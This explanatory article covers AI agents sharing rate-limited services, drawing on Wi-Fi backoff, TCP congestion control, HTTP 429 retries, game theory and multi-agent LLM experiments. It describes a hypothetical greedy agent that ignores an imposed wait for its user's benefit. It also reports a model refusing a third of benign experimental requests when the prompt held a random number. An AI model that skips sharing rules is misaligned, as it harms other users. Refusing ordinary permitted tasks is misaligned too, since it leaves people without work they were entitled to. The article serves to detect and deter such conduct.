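# Detecting and deterring greedy AI agents that compete for shared computational resources

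## How agents share capacity by waiting and slowing down

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, mostly by calling other software. It searches, runs code, sends requests to web services and acts on the replies. Agents that work for different users often depend on the same servers, job queues and network links. When their combined demand exceeds capacity, some requests have to wait. Many shared systems rely on a yielding norm, the expectation that each party waits or slows down when others need the resource. A greedy agent takes more than the sharing rule allows, for its own benefit rather than to do harm. Network engineers have dealt with greedy machines for decades, and their methods for sharing a crowded radio channel or link are the background to the newer problem of greedy agents.

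*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which many AI assistants, each serving a different user, call one application programming interface (API), a service that programs reach by sending it requests. The API has a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it serves in a given period. Each assistant can use the API heavily for its own user or hold back to keep the service available. If too many use it heavily, throttling slows everyone down. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to negotiate. They also decide too fast and too often for users to approve each step, so users can steer them only through general instructions given in advance.

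Sharing capacity is a social dilemma because each party has reason to serve itself, but all are worse off when everyone does so than when everyone holds back. An assistant that yields slows down its own user, while the benefit is spread across all the others. Something similar has already happened on the open web. Willis and colleagues note that crawlers gathering training data for language models have sent some small code-hosting sites so many requests that the sites went offline.

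### Random waiting in Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi devices, or stations, share a radio channel. If two of them transmit at the same moment, their frames (the units in which they send data) collide and neither gets through. In the usual mode of IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, nobody hands out turns. Each station instead follows a procedure that Raya, Aad and colleagues (2006), in *DOMINO*, a study of Wi-Fi cheating, set out roughly as follows:

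1. The station senses the channel until it has been idle for a short fixed interval.
2. The station draws a random number of time slots to wait. This wait is its backoff, and the range from which it draws is the contention window.
3. It counts down while the channel stays idle. If another station starts transmitting, it freezes the count and resumes when the channel is free again.
4. At zero, it transmits.
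5. If no acknowledgement comes back, the station treats the frame as lost in a collision, doubles its contention window and draws a new backoff.
6. After a successful transmission, it resets the window to the minimum.

Suppose the window runs from 0 to 15, and station A draws 4 while station B draws 9. After four idle slots, A transmits and B freezes its countdown with 5 slots left. When the channel clears, B resumes from 5, while A must draw a new number from 0 to 15 if it has another frame to send. B then goes first with probability 10/16, so a station that lost one round has an advantage in the next.

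Doubling the window after each collision makes stations wait longer on average when more of them are competing, without any station needing to know how many others there are. Two stations that start together and draw from 16 values pick the same one with probability 1/16. If they collide, both draw from 32 values, and the probability falls to 1/32. With more stations, collisions are more frequent and windows grow further. Larger windows also leave the channel idle for longer, so a station shrinks its window again after a successful transmission. The arrangement is fair only if all stations draw from the same range, because a station that keeps its window small transmits more often than the others.

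### Congestion collapse and the TCP rule

On the wired internet, the shared resource is a link, and traffic waits for it in a queue at a router (called a gateway in older literature). Most file transfers and web pages have long used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). A TCP sender splits data into packets, and the receiver returns acknowledgements. The sender's window is the number of packets it may have sent but not yet had acknowledged, so a larger window means a higher sending rate. According to a draft of *Congestion Control Principles* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, the original protocol had no rule for shrinking this window when the network was congested.

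In October 1986, data throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, as Jacobson (1988) reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. The senders' timers were largely the cause. A sender resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time. As queues lengthen, acknowledgements come late, and a badly set timer expires for packets that are still queued. The sender then adds duplicates, which lengthen the queue and cause more timers to expire. In one connection that Jacobson traced, only 35% of the available bandwidth was used productively, and some of the data was sent five times.

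A network in this state suffers congestion collapse, in which it is busy with failed or repeated transmissions and completes little useful work. John Nagle had predicted it, and during 1986 and 1987 it slowed or cut off many widely scattered sites for long periods, according to the IETF's *Gateway Congestion Control Survey* (1991). BBN, the firm that maintained the backbone, responded by adding link capacity, while Jacobson, working with Mike Karels, changed how the senders behaved.

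Besides better timers, the repair included a rule for the window. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a sender could take a lost packet as a sign of congestion. With *W* for the window in packets, the rule is:

- for each round trip without a loss, *W* becomes *W* + 1;
- on a loss, *W* becomes *W*/2.

This is additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the best-known form of congestion control. A short trace shows its effect on two senders sharing a path that can hold 22 packets. The trace assumes that both senders lose a packet whenever the path overflows. It omits slow start, in which a real sender drops to one packet after a timeout and climbs quickly back towards the halved window.

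| Round trip | Sender A | Sender B | Total | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 3 | 22 | path full |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 24 | overflow |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | both halve |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 24 | overflow |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 12 | both halve |
| 15 | 14 | 10 | 24 | overflow |
| 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 | both halve |

Adding one packet to each window leaves the gap between the senders unchanged, but halving both windows halves the gap, from 16 packets to 8, then 4, then 2. The senders move towards equal shares without exchanging messages. If B ignored the losses and never halved its window, A would keep halving its own and B would use the capacity A gave up.

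Jacobson used a model of queue length to explain why senders should cut their traffic by a factor and not by a fixed amount. The average queue length in interval *i* is *L*ᵢ = *N* + γ*L*ᵢ₋₁, where *N* represents new traffic and γ the effect of traffic left over from the previous interval, including the retransmissions it causes. Under congestion, γ is large and the queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. A network saturates easily and recovers slowly, so senders that increased by a factor would overshoot repeatedly. They should therefore increase slowly, but they do have to increase, because the network doesn't signal when they are using less than they could. Jacobson was less sure how large each increase should be, but thought one packet per round trip was almost certainly too much.

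The test ran four simultaneous one-megabyte transfers over a shared link that could carry about 25 kilobytes per second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and one got 0.5, and the rest of the capacity was wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions and the transfers used the full link, but two got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5. The shares were unequal even though no sender cheated, because the slower two were sending to machines with older software that acknowledged packets in batches, which led to burstier sending and more losses. Jacobson concluded that rules at the endpoints can keep traffic within capacity but cannot ensure fair shares, since only the gateways, where the flows meet, have enough information to do that. Fair queueing, in which the router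 divides up the link, follows from the same observation.

### Refusals and retries on the web

Web services ration requests instead of packets. A server that has received too many requests from one client can refuse more with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*. The refusal may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before a new request. In their example, a website allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour, and its refusal gives a wait of 3,600 seconds. A server does not have to use the code or include the header, and the standard does not specify how a server identifies users or counts requests.

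Providers of AI models also use the 429 code. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for customers of its Claude models, describes caps on the number of requests and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that each organisation can use per minute. The allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, so the API may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second and refuse a short burst. Anthropic also limits how fast usage can grow. Each minute, an organisation can go at most one step above its recent peak. If usage rises faster, the API returns a 429 even when the organisation is below its ordinary cap. This resembles TCP's additive increase, except that here the provider enforces it.

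After a refusal, clients commonly use exponential backoff, doubling their wait after each failure (1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on) up to some maximum. But doubling alone keeps clients synchronized if they are refused at the same time. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of 100 workers that a provider refuses at the same moment. All of them compute the same wait and return together. If the provider has room for 60, the other 40 fail together and retry together after a longer wait.

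Jitter, a random component in the wait, helps keep clients from retrying at the same time. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes randomness as protection against systematically doing the wrong thing when one lacks the information to do the right thing. With "full jitter", a client draws its wait uniformly between zero and the current exponential limit, which is nearly the same as the Wi-Fi procedure but uses seconds instead of slots. A Retry-After header can undo the effect. If 80 clients receive the same instruction to wait 30 seconds and follow it exactly, they all retry at once, so tianpan.co recommends treating the value as a minimum and adding a random extra wait.

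A retry storm occurs when retries add to an overload and prolong it. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between AI providers when one fails, gives an example with language models. One hundred parallel threads lose their main provider and all turn at once to a substitute that accepts 15 requests a minute. The substitute serves a few threads and refuses the others, which wait exactly two seconds and retry together. At that rate, 85 waiting threads would make about 2,500 attempts a minute for 15 places. A wait of min(30, 2ᵃ + *u*) seconds, where *a* counts the attempts and *u* is random between 0 and 1, ended the crashes, and a run of 750 requests finished without a dropped connection. This formula adds little jitter, because it spreads each wave of retries over only one second, and once *a* reaches 5 the cap makes every wait exactly 30 seconds. Full jitter would spread the retries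 much more widely.

At a limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take about six minutes, and no choice of wait can shorten that. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains that backoff helps with a short spike by spreading it out, but helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total work sent. It does so when there are few clients and each finishes one request before starting the next. When there are very many clients, or one client launches new requests without waiting for the old ones, backoff only delays the load. Brooker says backoff works for TCP and Ethernet because relatively few senders share the resource and slowing them down reduces the work. AI agents may not meet that condition, because an agent that starts five tool calls in parallel, or hands parts of its task to sub-agents, can back off on every call and still keep adding load.

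Retries add even more load when software has several layers. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, if a request passes through five layers and each makes three tries, the load on the database at the bottom can rise 243-fold (3⁵). The article calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. A developer can cause this problem without bad intent by writing an ordinary retry loop without thinking about other clients.

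Better client-side rules can prevent many rejected requests. Clients that share a quota cannot see one another's load, so they have to guess when to retry. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) tests two algorithms that improve the timing of retries, one of which uses pooled data on request outcomes. In emulations with up to 100 clients, the algorithms cut 429 errors by as much as 97.3% compared with exponential backoff, while jobs took modestly longer to complete. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of language-model agents, uses almost the same rule as TCP. It raises the number of simultaneous calls by 0.5 at each step while response times stay within a target, and halves it when they exceed the target or a 429 arrives.

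### Who controls the wait

In Wi-Fi, TCP and web APIs, the party that is supposed to wait or slow down also controls whether it does. A Wi-Fi station picks its own random backoff time, and Raya and colleagues obtained more than a fair share with only minor changes to a network card's driver. The IETF's *TCP Congestion Control* (1999) requires senders to use its algorithms, but each sender maintains its own congestion window, which the document describes as "a sender-side limit". AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to Amazon's software kits for calling its web services, explains how customers can choose the retry strategy and the number of retries, with jittered backoff as the default. A scheduler such as *HiveMind* restrains only the agents whose operator routes their requests through it.

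All requests pass through a gatekeeper, such as a Wi-Fi access point, a router or an API provider. The gatekeeper can measure, delay or refuse requests, but it cannot make a client wait before sending a request, and it does not see the random number that the client drew to set its waiting time.

Whether self-interested agents will keep waiting is a question for game theory. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. All agents may be worse off in a Nash equilibrium than they would be under another combination of strategies. A state in which every agent waits is an equilibrium only if no agent can gain by being the only one to stop.

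## What counts as greed and what only looks like it

An agent is greedy if it takes more of a resource than a sharing rule allows and the agent or its user benefits from the excess. The rule can be a written cap, such as 50 requests an hour, or a convention that the other users follow, such as doubling the wait after each refused request.

The third condition follows an assumption from research on Wi-Fi. In *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues studied users who tamper with their wireless cards to get more of the channel. (CSMA/CA is the listen-and-wait procedure that Wi-Fi uses.) The researchers assumed that these users are rational and not malicious, so they harm others only when they gain by it. Someone who cheats for gain will stop when cheating no longer benefits them, so a gatekeeper can influence cheaters by changing how much they gain. This would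 not influence a party that would behave the same way without a gain.

### Attacks, faults and heavy use

An attacker who floods a server to take it offline breaks the same limits as a greedy agent. But the attacker wants the damage and may accept a loss to cause it, so a penalty that cancels the value of the extra capacity won't end the attack.

Faulty software can exceed a limit without benefiting anyone. ncubelabs' *From 429s to Guardrails* describes an incident at the small firm in which a configuration change sent more background work from about two dozen agents to one AI provider. Many of the agents shared an account key, so their requests counted against a single rate limit. Once the provider began refusing requests, the agents' retries added to the load, and the firm was crowding out its own agents. It fixed the problem by reducing and rerouting the background work.

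Some faults do help the agent that has them. A careless retry loop that wins extra capacity for its user meets all three conditions, so it is greedy whatever the developer intended. Complaining to the developer may be enough to get it fixed. But an operator who knows about the complaint and keeps the loop is cheating in the ordinary sense.

Heavy use within the rules is not greed, however much it slows others down. Salesforce's *Building a Distributed Persistent Queue That Scaled AI Workloads 5x* describes an agent that writes sales emails. Customers often assign it thousands of leads at once, so the company put a queue in front of the shared language model. The queue sends replies to interested buyers before first emails to new leads. Unequal shares don't prove greed either, since they arose in Jacobson's test of congestion avoidance without any cheating.

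A social dilemma can also exist without a rule to break, as may be the case for the assistants that Willis and colleagues describe. If the API's cap permits heavy use and nobody has agreed to hold back, an assistant that uses the API heavily is self-interested but not greedy. It becomes greedy only if it ignores a norm of yielding to others.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user tells an agent only to "finish fast". A server rejects the agent's request and imposes a 30-second wait, but the agent retries at once. The agent is greedy even though the user never asked it to break a rule and its instructions don't mention other people, because the user's wish for speed does not suspend the server's rule, and the user gains from the early retry. A language model's intent is hard to establish and no gatekeeper can observe it, so it is better to judge an agent by what it takes and who benefits. Greed also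 requires a rule or norm to break. In an experiment by Anthropic, some agents polled a job queue 30 times a second, and whether they were greedy depends on whether any rule or norm limited polling.

Exceeding a limit is ignorance rather than greed if neither the agent nor its operator could have known about the limit. After the first 429 response, ignorance no longer excuses an agent that carries on regardless. If the operator knew the limit but left it out of the agent's instructions, the excess counts as greed from the start, and the operator is responsible.

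A user who pays for priority may get ten times as much capacity as others and wait less for it. If the provider sells priority, this is not greed, because the sharing rule allows it. Greed means taking more than the rule allows, not more than an equal share. Other users may think the rule is unfair, but that is a complaint about the provider.

The rule also has to specify what it applies to, such as each call or each user. An agent that runs five calls in parallel and backs off correctly on each one complies with a per-call rule but may break a per-user rule. If the rule doesn't specify this, there is no fact about whether the agent is greedy, and the provider has to write a better rule to settle the question.

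### Why similar agents make the same choice

Synchronised demand is the hardest case to tell apart from greed. Many agents make the same request at the same moment because they reason alike, and each may be well within its allowance. The server receives a burst of requests, refuses most of them, and then receives another burst. Greedy agents retrying too soon would produce the same pattern, so a detector that looks only for bursts will wrongly flag compliant agents.

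The standard model of this situation is the El Farol problem (Arthur, 1994, *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*), named after a bar in Santa Fe. In the usual version, 100 people want to go to the bar on Thursday night, but only if no more than 60 turn up. They decide at the same time without consulting one another. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that a forecast turns out false when most people share it and act on it.

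Better forecasting cannot solve the problem if everyone makes the same forecast. If all 100 people follow the same fixed rule, either all of them go or none do. They do better if each goes with some probability, for instance by rolling a die. Random backoff in Wi-Fi serves the same purpose.

Copies of one language model with the same prompt are like identical customers. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a theoretical study of how anonymous agents can take on distinct roles, gives such copies as an example. It adds that a random number doesn't help if all agents see the same one.

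### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers, A and B. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to A, send it to B or wait. If a server received more requests than it could handle, a lottery determined which ones it processed. B could process two jobs per round. A was down for two rounds and then recovered and could process six, but the status report all the agents read was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable.

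To isolate the last choice, the researchers scripted the first three rounds so that seven jobs finished and nine remained. The nine agents then all received the same true message, that A had just processed a request. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed in the last round is

*C*(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B completes eight jobs, six on A and two on B. Sending all nine to A completes only six and leaves B unused. When nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents also had a description of how A could recover, all nine chose A in all 24 trials. In a later comparison of five models, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each sent at least 212 of 216 requests to A, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of its 216 to B, the smaller server, and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

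Greed does not explain the loss. The instructions allowed one request per round, and no agent sent more. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job. If the other eight agents choose A, an agent that joins them succeeds with probability 6/9, while one that switches to B is certain to succeed, so a purely selfish agent that foresaw the others' choices would have switched.

This argument has a gap because the agents did not know that only nine jobs remained. When the researchers told them, Haiku still chose A every time. Telling Luna raised its share of requests to A under one layout of the status report and lowered it under the other. The agents also could not see one another's choices, so none could be sure that the others would all pick A. But selfish agents that knew the capacities and allowed for this uncertainty would each choose A with probability 0.81. In this Nash equilibrium,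 nine such agents would complete 7.29 jobs on average, over one more than these agents did.

To test whether identical inputs were the cause, Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each prompt. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different ones. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

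| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of its requests to A in both conditions with numbers (160 and 158 out of 216). With a common number, however, agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, and seven of the 24 groups sent most of their requests to B, which could handle only two. With different numbers, some agents in each group chose A and others chose B. The numbers had no effect on Haiku's choices and very little on Luna's, so the remedy works only for some models.

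Crowding does not always waste capacity. With *n* jobs left, *h* rounds to go and capacities *a* and *b*, the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A is

min{*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)} − min{*n*, *ha*}.

This is 8 − 6 = 2 for nine jobs and one round, but zero with only six jobs or with a second round. Haiku's agents chose A every time in these variants too, and their losses matched the formula exactly.

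### A warning that kept agents on the crowded road

The agents in the server experiment chose only once, and might have chosen better with more experience. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested repeated choices. Fifty agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes on a road used by *n* of the *N* agents, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and might switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid the predicted rush.

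When 47 agents take one road and 3 take the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switches alone takes 26.4. The agents passed up this 69-minute saving for 100 rounds. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction but did not lock onto one road, and groups of people given the same warning stayed close to an even split.

In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, as the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. Greedy agents would have ended up better off than everyone else.

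*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports on agents on a circle that read one another's relative positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay. GPT agents synchronized when they read the positions as numerical summaries but never when they read them as histograms, while Claude agents showed the reverse under the stronger of two settings. An operator therefore cannot assume that a format that keeps one model's agents from synchronizing will do the same for another's.

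### Overload compared with coin flips

A useful baseline is how often a shared resource would overload if agents chose at random. Mori and Johnson (2026) calculated this in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* for a version of the El Farol problem with three or four language-model agents. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. A request earned a point if total demand stayed within the capacity *C*, and holding back earned a point if demand exceeded *C*. Otherwise, the agent lost a point. The agents knew *C* and the number of agents *N*, and saw the demand in recent rounds.

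If each of *N* agents tosses a weighted coin and requests with probability *p*, average demand is *Np*. Setting *p* = *C*/*N* makes this equal to capacity. For three agents and one unit, *p* is 1/3, and the outcomes are:

- no requests, with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27;
- one request, with probability 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27;
- two or three requests, which overload the resource, with probability 7/27, or 25.9%.

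For four agents and two units, *p* is 1/2 and the resource overloads in 31.25% of rounds. In this second setting, Mori and Johnson found that groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%.

The comparison between large and small models is weak evidence. The 43 runs also differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the two figures. In groups of three with one unit, changing personality alone raised the share of rounds in which agents overloaded the resource from 25% when all were prompted to be cautious to 89% when all were prompted to be optimistic.

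The agents also had no reason to match the coin-flip baseline, because it serves the system and they were playing for points. Mori and Johnson show that with three agents and one unit, the expected number of winners is highest at *p* = 1/2, which overloads the resource half the time. With four agents and two units, a similar calculation gives an equilibrium in which each agent requests with a probability of about 0.65 and the resource overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is close to what independent, self-interested players would produce, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

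Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike. If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

Var(*A*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With four agents and *p* = 1/2, the variance of demand is 1 when they choose independently and 4 when they always choose the same. In the second case, demand is always either zero or four, and overload rises from 31.25% to 50%. Correlation alone cannot explain the larger models' results, however. Their overloads in 72.5% of rounds imply an average demand of at least 2.18, since each overload takes at least three requests. That average is above capacity, so the larger models must also have made too many requests.

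The agents that asked too often were not greedy, because the game had no sharing rule to break and the agents that asked most did badly. Across all the runs, almost half of the agents belonged to a group that made a request in about 85% of rounds and rarely got anything. Three agents made a request in every round and never succeeded.

Synchrony matters more when the resource is scarce. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for between one and six units and compared their choices with independent coin flips. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin flips caused the fewest overloads. When it was well above half, mixed groups of models that adapted to results did better and almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson attributes this to the agents forming blocs, typically two blocs of three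 and one loner. Three agents acting together overload a capacity of two but fit within a capacity of four.

These results are weak evidence about current AI agents. The models were tiny by present standards, with between 124 and 410 million parameters, and they only predicted the next number in a list of past demand. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability of making a request, and the agents had no information about the capacity or the number of other agents. In the version with the most social behaviour, Johnson imposed the group mechanism from outside. The arithmetic about blocs and capacity does not depend on the models, and it agrees with Ezaki and colleagues' finding that crowding does no harm when the chosen server has room for everyone.

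### Which remedy fits which cause

An agent that skips its wait because it benefits from skipping is greedy and should be deterred. A gatekeeper can slow it down or charge it until skipping no longer benefits it. Random waits won't help, because the agent will ignore them like any other wait.

Deterrence is a poor remedy for synchronised demand because the agents' behaviour already hurts them. Agents that pass up a saving of 69 minutes for 100 rounds are unlikely to respond to a small fine. A signal strong enough to change their behaviour may make them all switch at once. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning in the road game with plain travel times, between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the emptier road in the next round, which moved the traffic jam to that road.

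Synchronised agents need a difference between them. The difference can be random, as with jitter, provided that each agent makes its own draw and acts on it. Some models can randomise their own choices when they have a way to do so. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents had to avoid holding the same role as their neighbours and could roll a die with weights they chose. Claude Opus 5.5 used weighted rolls to break ties, reasoning that a neighbour with the same role sees the same situation. That task was easier than the server problem because neighbours never moved at the same moment.

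Letting the model decide how to use a random number is risky. Opus refused 72 of 216 requests in the server experiment when the prompt contained one. One rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and left the others free to choose. It raised Haiku's result from 6 jobs to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also chose B. When the rule also sent the others to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. Mori and Johnson recommend having the model set a probability and ordinary code make the draw.

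Random draws still leave some capacity unused because the number of agents that land on each server varies. Completing all eight jobs every time requires a scheduler that tracks every waiting job and assigns seven to A and two to B. If the gatekeeper enforces these assignments, they also limit greedy agents.

The two problems can also occur together. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, included a task in which agents harvest a common resource. When agents tried to predict what the others would do, they expected the others to harvest, so they harvested first and exhausted the resource. If a sharing rule had covered the resource, they would all have been greedy at the same moment, for the same reason. Giving such agents different random numbers would spread out their requests but not reduce how much each agent takes.

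## Why a selfish agent gains by not waiting

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a channel that carries one transmission per time slot. Each always has something to send and cares only about its own successes. In each slot, each agent sends with probability *p*, and a transmission succeeds only if the other agent stays silent. If both use *p* = 1/2, each succeeds in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of slots. If A moves to *p* = 1 while B stays at 1/2, A succeeds in half of all slots and B never succeeds. If both move to *p* = 1, every transmission collides. The table gives A's success rate, then B's.

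| | B sends half the time | B always sends |
|---|---|---|
| A sends half the time | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A always sends | 1/2, 0 | 0, 0 |

Always sending never leaves A worse off than sending half the time, and it leaves A better off whenever B is sometimes silent. The same is true for B. Each agent sending half the time is therefore not an equilibrium, even though both do better that way than when both always send. The incentive to cheat is slightly weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating leaves a player better off whatever the other player does. Here, if B always sends, A gets nothing whether it sends or waits.

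The temptation grows with the size of the group. Phan, Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks*, give the general form for *N* nodes. Node *i* succeeds with probability

*uᵢ* = *pᵢ* × (the product of 1 − *pⱼ* over all other nodes *j*),

and the best probability for all of them to share is 1/*N*. With 20 nodes, each then succeeds in about 1.9% of slots, and the channel as a whole carries a successful transmission in 38% of them. If one node starts sending in every slot while the other 19 keep to 1/20, it succeeds in 38% of slots, 20 times its earlier share. The channel is exactly as productive as before, but one node now has all of it.

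### A Wi-Fi station that shortens its wait

A Wi-Fi station does not set its sending probability directly, but a cheater can raise it by shrinking the contention window. Čagalj and colleagues modelled a cheater that picks a window *W* and keeps it fixed, even after collisions. It draws its wait from the *W* values between 0 and *W* − 1, so it waits (*W* − 1)/2 slots on average and sends in the next one. That makes one transmission every (*W* + 1)/2 slots, or a sending probability of

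τ = 2/(*W* + 1).

A station with a window of 31 sends in a given slot with probability 1/16, and shrinking the window to 7 raises that to 1/4. At *W* = 1 the station sends in every slot.

The cheater's throughput is *r* = τ*c*₁/(τ*c*₂ + *c*₃), where the three *c* terms depend on how often the other stations send and on how long frames, collisions and idle slots last. If the other stations' behaviour stays fixed, the slope of *r* with respect to τ is *c*₁*c*₃/(τ*c*₂ + *c*₃)², which is positive unless some other station sends in every slot. Each cut in *W* therefore raises throughput by raising τ. The real gain is larger than the formula gives, because compliant stations double their windows in response to the extra collisions, which leaves more of the channel to the cheater.

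To check the formula, Čagalj and colleagues simulated 20 stations, including one cheater, scattered over 100 by 100 metres. Each station produced a 1,050-byte frame every 5 milliseconds, enough for a single station to fill the channel. They ran five 50-second simulations at each setting. As they shrank the cheater's window, its throughput rose at the expense of the other 19 stations, and the results closely matched the formula.

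With several cheaters, the outcome depends on what they all choose. In the one-shot version of the game, each cheater picks its window once, without knowing what the others will pick, and the model leaves compliant stations out. Every equilibrium of this game has at least one station at *W* = 1, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose every cheater picks a window above 1. Then none of them sends in every slot, so each sometimes has the channel to itself.
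2. Any one of them would get more throughput from a smaller window. It can gain by changing its choice alone, so the combination is not an equilibrium.
3. Now suppose at least one station is at *W* = 1. It sends in every slot, so all the other stations get nothing at any window and cannot gain by changing.
4. The station at *W* = 1 cannot gain either. If it is the only one there, it already has its best window. If it has company, it gets nothing whatever it does.

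So a combination is an equilibrium exactly when at least one station is at *W* = 1. In one family of equilibria, only one station is at *W* = 1, and it takes the whole channel. In the other, two or more stations are at *W* = 1, and no station gets any data through.

Čagalj and colleagues consider total collapse the most likely outcome, because every cheater wants as much of the channel as it can get. A cheater that must choose its window without knowing the others' choices does best to pick 1, since no other window ever gets it more of the channel and 1 sometimes does. This is true even though most equilibria have a single winner (62 of 63 with two cheaters and windows from 1 to 32). The prediction of collapse depends on stations losing nothing by transmitting. If each attempt drained the battery, a station with no chance of success would prefer to stay silent, and a single winner would be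 more likely.

The cheaters could do much better by cooperating. When ten of the 20 stations cheated and all ten used the same window, their combined throughput was highest at a window of 30. In the one-shot game, none of them would keep to that window, although penalties in repeated play can change that.

The result assumes that every station always has frames to send, that all frames are the same size, and that every station can hear every other. A station that sends a few frames an hour has little to gain from a small window, and a cheater at *W* = 1 cannot silence a receiver that is out of its range. The payoff counts only throughput, not delay, energy or the risk of getting caught.

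### Senders that ignore congestion

A router queues packets that arrive together, so they don't destroy each other as Wi-Fi frames do. Nagle (1985) pointed out in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* that a first-come, first-served queue still rewards greed, because it gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets.

Suppose ten senders share a link that carries 60 packets a second, and each sends 6 a second. If one of them raises its rate to 60, 114 packets arrive each second. If the router drops the excess at random, the greedy sender gets 60/114 of the link, or about 32 packets a second, and the others get about 3 each. If all ten send 60, each gets 6 through again, and the router drops 90% of what arrives.

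On a single link the lost packets only waste effort, but on a longer path they can stop all useful traffic. Nagle showed this with an imaginary switch that has unlimited memory and so never discards a packet for lack of room. Each packet starts with a lifetime, 15 seconds by default, and every switch subtracts at least one second from it. Under constant overload, the queue grows until any packet that gets out has only one second left. The next switch subtracts that second and discards the packet, so nothing arrives. In a test on Nagle's own network, where a fast local network fed a 9,600-baud line, the queue reached 916 packets. The TCP connection timed out before the queue could grow to the predicted limit, so the test confirmed the build-up but not the total loss.

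Nagle compared this social dilemma to the tragedy of the commons, in which overuse ruins shared grazing land. Nagle saw a risk even though the players on a network are programs, because a programmer can tune a program to get the best performance for one machine and ignore the rest. One popular workstation maker's software already showed signs of such tuning. Telephone networks had a similar problem with devices that rapidly redialled failed calls, and some countries, including Brazil, banned them. Nagle doubted that orders or appeals would work on a computer network, because it is hard to define good behaviour in terms of what an outsider can observe. Nagle instead proposed fair queueing as a way to reward good behaviour.

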